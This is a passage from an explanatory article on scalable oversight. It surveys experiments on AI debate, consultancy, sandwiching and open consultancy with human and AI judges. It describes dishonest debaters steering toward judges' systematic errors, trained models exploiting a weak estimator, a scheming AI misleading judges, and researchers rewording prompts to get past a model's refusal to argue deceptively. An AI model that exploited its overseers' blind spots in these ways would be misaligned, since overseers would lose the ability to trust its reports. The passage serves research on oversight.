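A proof that honesty wins under optimal play doesn't guarantee that AIs will learn to play that way. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports an experiment that trained two copies of a small language model, with about a billion parameters, as prover and estimator on questions about long reading passages. The models drifted into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou argue that the small scale was not the only cause, and that the theory's incentives don't carry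 over to the way models learn. But a model that small may not be able to break an argument down sensibly, so the result is weak evidence about what much larger models would do.

### Mistakes that debaters can exploit

The judge's last step in the payments dispute is to read one number, but in a debate about a long mathematical proof it may be to decide whether one line follows from another when both contain unfamiliar terms. Irving and colleagues suggest that a judge can sometimes do this from the logical form alone, but they expect readers to be uneasy about the idea and say that only experiments can show whether people are good at it. The judge also needs access to some fact that the debaters can't fake, such as the coin itself in a debate about how it landed.

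Random mistakes by the judge are tolerable in training because they should average out over many debates, as *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* points out. Systematic mistakes are much more dangerous because a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards them. Suppose the judge always misreads the same ten of the 1,024 payments, and Alice knows which ones. She can build her false total on one of the misread figures, and the judge will confirm that figure despite reading 99% of payments correctly. A judge's accuracy on ordinary questions can therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy on the questions that debaters choose. We have reason to expect such weak points in human judges, since Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that manipulative presentation shifts people's verdicts even when the evidence stays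 the same.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a partial remedy. If the judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, the rules can let Bob overrule that share of the judge's answers. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that would still hold despite that many errors, wherever they fall.

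This makes the judge harder to exploit, but it also makes some true claims impossible to defend. If Bob could overrule 1% of the look-ups in the payments dispute, he would beat even an honest Alice by overruling the look-up of the single payment left at the end. It is also unclear which questions the share should be measured over. Training may lead debaters to ask questions so unusual that the judge usually gets them wrong, even if it rarely errs on ordinary ones.

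Another proposal is to use several judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) showed that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that diverse juries might reduce the risk. If seven judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is right 87% of the time. But if all seven misread the same payment, the majority is wrong about it, and adding more judges like them doesn't help. AI judges are especially likely to make the same errors because, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes, they share training data and model families.

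Carro and colleagues tested juries of AI models, and their results suggest that a jury's variety matters more than its size. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven didn't significantly change accuracy. When juries of seven discussed a debate before giving their final verdicts, accuracy rose from 58% to 64% in juries that mixed several models. In juries made up of copies of one model, it fell from 51% to 48%, which could be chance. The researchers also gave the mixed juries varied personas, so it isn't clear whether the different models or the different personas helped.

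### Proofs that a computer checks

For questions that people can state exactly, mathematics offers a way to avoid the problems of hidden flaws and biased judges. When someone submits a proof in Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from what came before by fixed rules. Nobody has to find the faulty step, and persuasive writing has no effect on the kernel. Once the kernel accepts a proof, it doesn't matter how strong or honest the prover was, even if it was a superhuman AI that would have lied if it could.

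The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it after several independent checks, as they reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

People have to judge for themselves whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because the kernel cannot check this. The zeta function takes a complex number *s* and returns another. The hypothesis is that every *s* where the function equals zero has a real part of 1/2, except for the negative even numbers. Textbooks usually introduce the function as the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, but this sum only works when the real part of *s* is greater than 1. Mathematicians use a separate construction to extend the function to other numbers, including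 those the hypothesis is about.

A careless translation into Lean could produce a false "disproof" of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib gives the value 0 to infinite sums that do not converge in the required sense. If someone defined the zeta function by the sum alone, it would equal zero throughout the region the hypothesis concerns. The kernel would then accept a very short "disproof" in which every step is valid but the result is about the wrong function.

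Mathlib's own definition avoids this mistake, but readers need to understand its conventions. For example, the zeta function has no value at *s* = 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Mathlib therefore assigns one and excludes that point from its statement of the Riemann hypothesis. People also have to check that a proof doesn't add unproved assumptions. The kernel itself could contain a bug, so it is worth running independent checkers as well.

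Judging the statement takes enough number theory to recognise the right definitions and enough Lean to read them. One person may know both, or a number theorist and a Lean specialist can work together. They don't have to be able to prove the theorem or even follow the proof. They only need to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which are a tiny fraction of the 17 million lines. Once they have approved the statement, they can use it to check any later proof of the theorem, however capable the AI that wrote it.

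## Does debate help people judge questions they know little about?

Researchers have since tested whether people are good enough judges for debate to work. In most of their experiments, a judge who knows too little to be sure of the answer hears from people or AIs who know more, then chooses between a right answer and a wrong one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate is assigned the wrong answer half the time.

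### Judges who could not read the story

The early experiments used hard reading comprehension questions about long passages, taken from a collection called QuALITY. The debaters knew more than the judge because they could read the passage, while the judge had to rely largely on their arguments and on short quotations.

Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran the first two studies in 2022, with people as both debaters and judges. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains, the debaters had one turn in the first study and two in the second. Debate did not make the judges more accurate in either study, perhaps because one or two turns give debaters little chance to expose a bad argument.

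*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested longer debates with more skilled debaters. Its 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, acted as both debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories, so judges could almost never guess the answer from what they already knew. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer, and decided when to stop. A consultant had twice as much space per round, so judges could read the same amount under either protocol. The researchers also ran both protocols with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters.

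| Protocol | Sessions | Judge was right | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| Debate between AIs | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with an AI | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

The score is the logarithm (to base 2) of the probability that the judge gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Only the judges of human debates beat that on average, although the others were right at least 74% of the time. Overconfidence lowers the score sharply. A judge who is always 90% sure and is right 74% of the time scores −0.98 before the deduction for extra rounds.

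With human debaters, judges were right more often in debate than in consultancy by 10 percentage points, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in 25. With GPT-4 there was no clear difference, probably because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. This suggests that an opponent becomes more valuable as AIs get better at misleading people, though the comparison is rough because the researchers added consultancy and the AI debaters only after months of human debates, and the mix of participants changed in the meantime.

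In a debate, each side can quote passages that the other leaves out. Consultancies showed judges more of the story, an average of 5.8% against 3.5% in debates, but a dishonest consultant could choose passages that hid the truth. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, so nobody could answer the judge's final reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest that the rules could require another round in such cases. Even if this corrected all of these mistakes, accuracy would rise only from 84% to about 89%. The judge's ability also mattered. The two best judges made no mistakes in their 36 debates, and everyone in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. Picking out the best judges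 afterwards exaggerates such differences, but judges using the same protocol clearly weren't all equally good.

Akbir Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with AI debaters, again hiding the story from the judge. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says they got leading models to debate and persuade well by prompting them better. This time debate beat consultancy with human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) puts those judges' accuracy at up to 88%.

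Hiding a story from judges is a convenient way to simulate an AI that knows more than they do, but it leaves out much of what makes AI hard to oversee. The judges in these studies lacked only the text, and could follow every argument and understand every quotation. An overseer checking a proof or a medical diagnosis may have all the evidence and still not know what it means.

### Judges who could not program

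In 2024 a group at New York University tried to test debate with judges who understood the subject less well than the debaters. They hired five people who had never programmed, all of whom had been judges for Khan and colleagues. The judges saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the program would produce. Either two AIs debated the question or a single AI acted as consultant. Nothing was hidden from the judges this time, and they had a search engine, though on average they opened less than one web page per question.

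The group ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies. The first used easy programming problems and GPT-4 Turbo. The second used harder problems and Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help if the instructions mentioned lying or misleading, so the researchers had to remove those phrases. To make the false side more convincing, they also had another copy of the model forge a record of the program's run in which the values led to the wrong output.

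The researchers then dropped the project. On the easy problems, the AIs could not argue competently for a wrong answer, and on the harder ones both sides made too many mistakes. Judges did so well with a single consultant that there was little deception for a debate to expose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the findings as mostly negative, but the researchers didn't count them as evidence against debate because they thought the experiment had failed to create the situation it was meant to test. Their reading seems fairer, given that there were only 20 debates, but the pilots don't support debate either.

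### Judges who already had an opinion

Real overseers often have a view before they hear any argument. Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. The judges assessed statements such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. They gave an answer, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant for three rounds, and then answered again. The AIs received relevant scientific sources, which the judges apparently saw only as the AIs cited them, so some information was still hidden from the judges.

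Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across the same number of consultancies. Their probabilities were also better after debates, with a Brier score of 0.231, compared with 0.335 after consultancies. Judges would have scored 0.25 by answering 50% every time, which is better than they did after consultancies.

The study reports the largest benefit for people with mainstream views, who were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Only 6.9 points of that gap came from improvement during the debates, and most of the rest came from the consultants, who made the same group 7.5 points less accurate. Among sceptics, debate was 4.7 points ahead, which could be chance. The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports a lead for debate of 4 to 10 points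 across the two subjects.

The consultancies also provide a direct test of whether the truth is more persuasive than a lie. When the consultant contradicted the judge's initial answer, it changed the judge's mind 75% of the time if that answer was wrong and 51% of the time if it was right. The truth therefore had an advantage even without an opposing debater, but false arguments were still often persuasive.

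### When half the judges start from a false belief

The largest of these studies, by Carro and colleagues, was published in October 2026. It included five experiments with 507 people in total and used Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and mirror molecules.

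The researchers wanted to see whether debate could correct false beliefs without damaging true ones, so they arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief. In the questions about supersonic aircraft, for example, each participant first chose between two general statements:

- People have built aircraft that can fly at or above the speed of sound.
- People have not managed to build aircraft that do so reliably.

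The participant then chose between two statements that were more specific. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that it funded exploratory research and gave up because such flights were not viable. Someone who believes that supersonic aircraft don't exist will tend to pick the second. The general and specific answers matched in this way about two-thirds of the time. When too many people in an experiment held the same general belief, true or false, the researchers removed some of them at random.

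Each person then read one debate about the specific statements and answered again. Each side in the debate had three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy experiment, people questioned one AI instead of reading a debate. Everyone was told not to look anything up.

In the main debate experiment, which had 92 judges, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The gain looks more impressive than it is because accuracy started below 50%, with judges who held false general beliefs right only 20% of the time. If the debate had only made everyone forget their beliefs and toss a coin, accuracy would have risen to 50%. Taken alone, 57.6% accuracy among 92 judges is not clearly better than chance.

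Two of the other experiments strengthen the case for debate. Their participants also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone, so those answers can be added to the main result.

| Experiment | Judges | Right before | Right after | Share of wrong judges who switched | Share of right judges who switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
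| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 34% | 11% |
| Debate, before discussion with two AIs | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 35% | 26% |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 35% | 16% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 41% | 44% |

Across the three groups, 58 people moved from the wrong answer to the right one and 25 moved the other way. These counts give a better estimate of the gain, about 10 points instead of 16. So uneven a split would almost never happen by chance, which is good evidence that the gain is real. People who started out wrong were about twice as likely to change their minds as people who started out right. After consultancy, they were about equally likely to do so, as one would expect if judges could not tell a true argument from a false one.

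Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73%, while their accuracy fell slightly. In the main debate experiment, confidence rose from 58% to 68%. People who were highly confident after a debate were more likely to be right. Among those who had read a debate alone or before a discussion with other people, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% confident. An organisation could use confidence to decide which judgments need a second look, although only about 28% of judgments reached that threshold.

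Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after, an increase that could be due to chance. It is still unclear whether debate corrects the general belief or only the specific claim debated.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no experts checked them. The questions required factual knowledge but little reasoning. People could also question the consultant but only read the debate, so the number of advocates was not the only difference between the two protocols.

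### Votes and discussions among judges

The highest human accuracy in the study came from combining judges. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had already read the same debate in one of the three experiments. A majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

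Most of that gain came from the debates. Individual judges also improved, and about 61% of those in the two experiments with larger gains were right after reading a debate, so a simple majority vote added little. If three judges are each right 61.3% of the time and err independently, their majority should be right 66.7% of the time. The groups did worse than this, probably because the same arguments tend to mislead people who read the same debate. Weighting votes by confidence may have helped a little more, but the difference between the two kinds of vote amounts to two groups out of 72. The group members never met, so the result is about how to count judgments, not how people work together.

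Actual discussion helped less. In one experiment, small groups talked for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. In the other experiment, each person exchanged short messages with two AIs that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance. An organisation with three reviewers would probably do better to collect their answers separately than to hold a meeting, and it would save time.

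Discussion among AI judges can go wrong. In juries of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time during discussion, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the jury had to reach agreement, the minority gave way 54% of the time, and the jury's accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority seem to have been swayed more by being outnumbered than by better arguments, since those with the right answer gave it up at least as often as those with the wrong answer corrected theirs.

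### AI judges on the same questions

Carro and colleagues also gave the questions to AI models that score lower than the debaters on general benchmarks. Several of these models already knew most of the answers. GPT-5.2 was right 84.9% of the time before reading a debate and 90.4% after. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 92.9% to 96.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The people did far worse than any of these models, even with a debate and a weighted vote.

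The comparison is not a fair test of people against AI as overseers. The researchers selected people so that about half held a false belief, but did not select the models this way. The facts were also probably in the models' training data, while the people could not look anything up. But the selection can't explain the whole gap, because even people who began with the true general belief were right only 70.2% of the time after a debate. On these questions, asking GPT-5.2 would have been a more reliable way to get the right answer than holding a debate in front of a member of the public.

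GPT-5.2 may simply have remembered the facts rather than judged the arguments better, and memory would not help with a question whose answer nobody has written down. To separate knowledge from judgment, the researchers also instructed the AI judges to adopt the true or the false general belief, which lowered their starting accuracy to roughly 50%, close to the human figure. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, about as much as it helped people. Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. With a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while the accuracy of people with false beliefs in the main experiment rose from 20.0% to 44.4%.

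Even these conditions differ. A person who has never heard of Concorde really believes, though perhaps weakly, that supersonic airliners don't exist. The AI was instructed to take that view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model that kept its view may have been following the first instruction rather than misjudging the debate.

### Which features of debate helped

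Debate seems to help much more when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Human judges were most accurate, at 84% and 88%, in the two studies where debaters could quote a story the judge could not read. The later studies used different people and questions, so the figures are not directly comparable, but tests with AI judges show a similar pattern. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) covered a wider range of tasks, and when the debaters had no hidden text, debate did not clearly beat asking the weaker model directly. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief. If so, much of the benefit may come from showing the judge relevant evidence, which an organisation could also do with a good search tool or a rule that every claim must cite a source.

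The opponent, by contrast, helps judges keep answers that are already right. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, consultants corrected wrong answers at least as often as debates did, but they also talked many more people out of right ones. The COVID-19 study found the same pattern among judges with mainstream views. They moved from wrong to right in about 15.5% of sessions under each protocol, but from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies and only 8.6% of debates. Debate's whole advantage for this group therefore came from protecting correct judgments.

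Some of this advantage comes from comparing debate with consultancy. In consultancy, half of the judges hear only an argument for the wrong answer, whereas an AI in ordinary use mostly argues for the answer it considers correct. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recommends open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it prefers, as a cleaner comparison. None of the human studies above used it, so they provide little evidence about how debate would compare with an ordinary conversation with a mostly truthful AI. The gap would probably be smaller. Recchia and colleagues, whose AI was mostly right, found no clear gain in accuracy from showing people arguments for both answers.

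These studies also tested a looser kind of debate than the protocols with the strongest theoretical guarantees. The debaters could argue more or less as they pleased and did not have to keep splitting a claim into parts until the judge could check one directly. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines how far such debate can go. A disappointing result with free-form debate would not rule out a stricter protocol, but the stricter protocol would also have to be one that people could follow.

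None of these experiments included domain experts checking the same answers using their own methods. The consultancy results don't show how well such ad hoc oversight would work, because the judge still sees only what the rules allow and often can't look anything up. A virologist with an hour and a library might easily beat 70% on the COVID-19 claims, and a curious amateur with a search engine might too.

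The study by Michael and colleagues comes closest to a comparison with experts, though its "experts" were people who had read the story. From the debaters' own ratings of the questions, the researchers estimated that a fully informed person would agree with the official answer about 92.5% of the time. Judges who saw only a debate chose that answer 84% of the time. In the terms of the four-group test, expertise beat procedure by about 8 points, but anyone could acquire this expertise with half an hour of reading.

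## Do non-experts with a procedure do better than simply trusting the AI?

The debate experiments mostly compared debate with consultancy, but an organisation that uses AI can usually just accept the AI's own answer. Non-experts with a procedure improve accuracy only if they are right more often than the AI.

### The sandwiching design

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a way to study overseers who know less than the AI. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than one group of people but worse than another, so the model is "sandwiched" between them. The less capable group then tries to get expert-quality work out of the model. Cotra's main example was medical advice from GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of writing about illness, but it tended to imitate a random internet user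 instead of giving the best advice it could. People with no medical training would try to get good advice from it, and doctors would judge the results only at the end.

In a comment under the post, Cotra agreed that the experts should be "completely and totally absent from the training process". This puts the non-experts in a similar position to people overseeing a superhuman AI, because nobody they can ask knows the right answer. Unlike those people, the researchers can find out afterwards how often the non-experts were wrong.

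Sandwiching tests whether procedure matters more than expertise by comparing non-experts who have a procedure with experts. But if the experts' judgment is the standard of truth, the non-experts can at best match them. The design is therefore better at measuring how much a procedure narrows the gap between non-experts and experts than at showing that non-experts can do better.

Another commenter doubted that the gap would close easily. A business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract knows what the business needs but not the law. Although people have had this problem for centuries, an owner who also knows the law would still usually get a better contract.

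Researchers still use this design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-expert users guide a model as it writes a software requirements document. An expert's only role is to rate how well the finished document matches what the user wanted.

### Ordinary people and a 2022 chatbot

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first sandwiching experiment, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. One task used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, the reading questions from the early debate studies. There, people had five minutes to answer a question about a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, which made capable readers non-experts. The assistant was an Anthropic chat model that had the whole story but was weak by current standards.

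People could question the assistant however they liked, so this was a test of ad hoc oversight with a chatbot, not of a fixed protocol. All the questions had four options.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
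| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model did best alone when it reasoned through each question 20 times and a scoring model picked the most promising attempt. People using the model still scored about 10 points higher than that, so the two clearly did better together than either did alone. With the model's help, people closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on the exam questions and 63% on the reading questions. Both expert figures are rough. The exam figure is a guess at how a committee of specialists would do, and the reading figure comes from people with no time limit.

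The final results included only four participants for each task. Bowman and colleagues had hired five for each but reasonably excluded the best one, because sandwiching requires people who lack the relevant knowledge or skill. One of the two excluded people seemed to be unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. Working alone, they scored 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the reading questions, slightly better than the weighted votes of four assisted people. The comparison is loose because the assisted people answered a different sample of 100 questions.

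The participants also learned the right answer after each question, which real overseers can't do. This doesn't seem to have helped much, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the task. The weighted vote's overconfidence was a bigger problem. At 99% confidence, it was right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the reading questions.

### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

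The participants developed some sensible ways to question the assistant. They asked for definitions and simple facts before asking for an answer, and they restarted the conversation to test each option as a separate true-or-false question. These methods may explain the gain.

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found a different pattern. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. They did best when they sent none. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 when right and 5.8 when wrong. The researchers suggest that part of the gain came from the simple rule of answering the question yourself if you know the answer and otherwise deferring to the AI.

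A person who answers the questions they know and accepts the AI's answers to the rest can score higher than either would alone, without anyone examining the AI's reasoning. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 out of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 60, getting 15 of them right, for a total of 55. The AI gets 28 of those 40 and 42 of the other 60 right, for a total of 70. If the person keeps their own 40 answers and accepts the AI's answers to the other 60, they get 82 right.

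The 12-point gain over the AI comes entirely from questions that the person knows and the AI gets wrong. If *k* is the share of questions the person knows and *m* is the AI's accuracy on those questions, the gain is *k*(1 − *m*), or 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. It shrinks as the AI learns what the person knows:

| AI right on the 40 known questions | AI right on the other 60 | AI alone | With the rule | Gain |
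|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 42 | 70 | 82 | 12 |
| 36 | 48 | 84 | 88 | 4 |
| 40 | 51 | 91 | 91 | 0 |

In the last row, the AI still gets nine questions wrong and the person accepts all nine answers. The rule can also do harm if people are wrong about what they know. If the person is sure of the wrong answer to ten of the other 60 questions, overruling the AI on those ten loses about 7 points in the first row and 8.5 in the last, where there is no longer any gain to offset the loss.

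The rule relies more on domain expertise than on procedure. Someone who knew 80 of the answers would gain 24 points over the first AI instead of 12.

A rough calculation suggests that the rule could explain most of the 2022 result for exam questions. If people who scored 57.2% alone either knew an answer or guessed among four options, they knew about 43% of the answers. Deferring to a model with 57.2% accuracy on the rest would bring them to 75.6%, and they actually scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because the model was probably more accurate on the questions people knew than on the rest, which would make the rule less useful.

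The message counts are weaker evidence than they look. People ask more about hard questions, so the same pattern could appear even if asking helped. The pattern was also absent from the reading task, where participants could check the assistant's answers independently by asking for a quotation and searching the story for it.

### Questions that few people can answer

Recchia and colleagues designed their experiment with 192 people so that participants would rarely know the answer. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5 but not search the web. The instructions recommended the questioning methods from the 2022 experiment and included a comprehension test, which gave participants something closer to a procedure.

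The researchers arranged each person's four questions so that GPT-3.5's initial answer was right on exactly three, or 75%. (One passage of the preprint attributes this figure to GPT-4, but its appendix and the later conference version point to GPT-3.5.) With the assistant's help, people were right 71% of the time, 4 points below the assistant's initial answers.

In the paper, GPT-3.5's initial answer was wrong in 192 cases, one for each participant, and participants got 72 of those right. Since their overall accuracy was 71%, they must have got about 100 of the other 576 cases wrong, even though GPT-3.5's initial answer was right. Rejecting right answers lowered their accuracy by 13 percentage points, more than the 9 they gained by rejecting wrong ones.

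Only some of the 72 successes came from good oversight. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer when asked during the experiment. Another 12 involved slips, prior knowledge or conversations that produced nothing useful. In the remaining 40, about one in five of the assistant's errors, people caught the assistant contradicting itself or worked out the answer by combining several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may not work on an AI that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

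Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, they were more accurate than the other participants by a margin that chance would very rarely produce, though this analysis was unplanned. Their overall accuracy was 73%, and chance could explain the gap from GPT-3.5's 75%. The other participants' accuracy was 69%, clearly below GPT-3.5's. Only a quarter of GPT-3.5's initial answers were wrong, so even a large improvement on those would raise overall accuracy only slightly, and a study of this size could miss it. The arguments may have kept people from making the AI's answers worse, but there is no sign that they helped people do better than the AI alone.

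Better reasoners were only slightly more accurate. The correlation between accuracy and scores on a numeracy test was 0.25, so numeracy accounted for about 6% of the variation between people. A financial incentive made no clear difference, but it rewarded a reusable method more than a careful answer. Participants could earn £6 if GPT-3.5 became at least 10 percentage points more accurate on other questions by imitating their way of questioning it. Nobody earned the bonus, though one person's conversation raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. That person had used long exchanges that led the model to reconsider its answers, so the method probably worked by giving the model more reasoning steps.

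### Twenty minutes of web research

In the next experiment, people had more time and an independent source of information. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on the same four subjects. For each question, participants gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer, and gave a new probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final probability. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time.

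Half of them also received six AI-written suggestions about what to research. For example, one question was which of two Lojban sentences meant "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 argued that one sentence used the word for crying and the other used the word for screaming, and the top suggestions were to look up both words.

People with the suggestions were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group did better than GPT-4 alone, despite roughly 16 hours of research per person.

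People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. A well-calibrated overseer would sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer too, but their average confidence in wrong answers would fall. Suppose an overseer starts out 75% confident in each answer, and research exposes 40% of wrong answers. An overseer who finds nothing wrong should then be 83% confident. But their confidence would drop to zero for the 40% of wrong answers that research exposes, so their average confidence across all wrong answers would fall to 50%.

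The participants seem to have treated failing to find a contradiction as much stronger evidence than it was. One who accepted a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". The research helped somewhat, since people moved further towards GPT-4's answers when those answers were right than when they were wrong, but it didn't expose enough of the wrong ones.

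The suggestions themselves were part of the problem. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, specialists thought that only 39% of the suggestions, and even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority only 55%, would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The suggestions made people trust right answers less but did not reduce their trust in wrong ones. This result is disappointing, but a checklist written by a surgeon or a lawyer might have worked better.

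The experiment ran in two waves. In the first, people with the suggestions were right 72% of the time, slightly less often than people without them, who were right 74% of the time. In the second, the researchers added a $15 bonus for right answers and relaxed the rule about how long to search. The difference between the groups disappeared, but people without the suggestions were still right only 74% of the time, so the bonus didn't obviously help.

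Another ten people answered the questions using the web alone. Recchia and colleagues report that this group averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the other groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer may have lowered strong researchers' scores towards 75% as well as raising weak ones'. This is only weak evidence, because the group had ten people who were not randomly assigned, but it is consistent with the two high scorers whom Bowman and colleagues left out.

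Professional experience in law or medicine made no clear difference to accuracy in the main groups. This is weak evidence about the value of expertise, because the analysis combined all four subjects, and a nurse has no advantage in contract law or Lojban.

### Why open consultancy is harder to beat

The freelancers had an open consultant, an AI that argued for the answer it preferred. A protocol that beats ordinary consultancy can easily fail to beat open consultancy. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones after hearing the AI's argument. On two-option questions, the judge's accuracy depends on how often the AI argues for the right answer:

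| Share of the AI's answers that are right | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (ordinary consultancy) | 60% | 50% |
| 75% (open consultancy) | 70% | 75% |
| 90% (open consultancy with a better AI) | 76% | 90% |

The judge is equally discerning in every row. A debate protocol that made this judge right 72% of the time would beat ordinary consultancy by 12 percentage points and open consultancy with the weaker AI by only 2. It would do worse than open consultancy with the better AI and worse than accepting either AI's answers without question.

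Fabien Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed an even stronger version, in which training rewards the AI for choosing and defending the answer the judge will find most convincing. If the truth is usually easier to defend, even a dishonest AI will learn to argue for it. To see how this could beat debate, suppose the judge reads only Spanish, the AI doesn't know this, and one key quotation in ten is in Spanish. In a debate, the judge can settle those cases but has to guess the rest, and so is right 55% of the time. An open consultant can't predict which quotations the judge will understand, so its best policy is always to argue for the true answer. If people then use the answer the AI chose, they are right every time.

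A debate researcher replied under the post that the experiments had assigned answers at random because a judge can otherwise score well just by deferring to a mostly accurate AI, as in the OpenTrust example. That makes it hard to tell how much information a protocol provides. Another commenter pointed out that when a judge can't tell truth from lies, a scheming AI that chooses its own answer can mislead the judge every time. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable AIs.

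Comparing a protocol with open consultancy shows whether it would improve on an organisation's current use of AI, while comparing it with ordinary consultancy gives some idea of what would happen if the AI often argued for wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published test in which a protocol with human judges had beaten open consultancy by a frontier model (one of the most capable available). In their own experiments, they used the looser version, without Roger's training, and still found no clear gain in overall accuracy.

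### Later tests with AI judges

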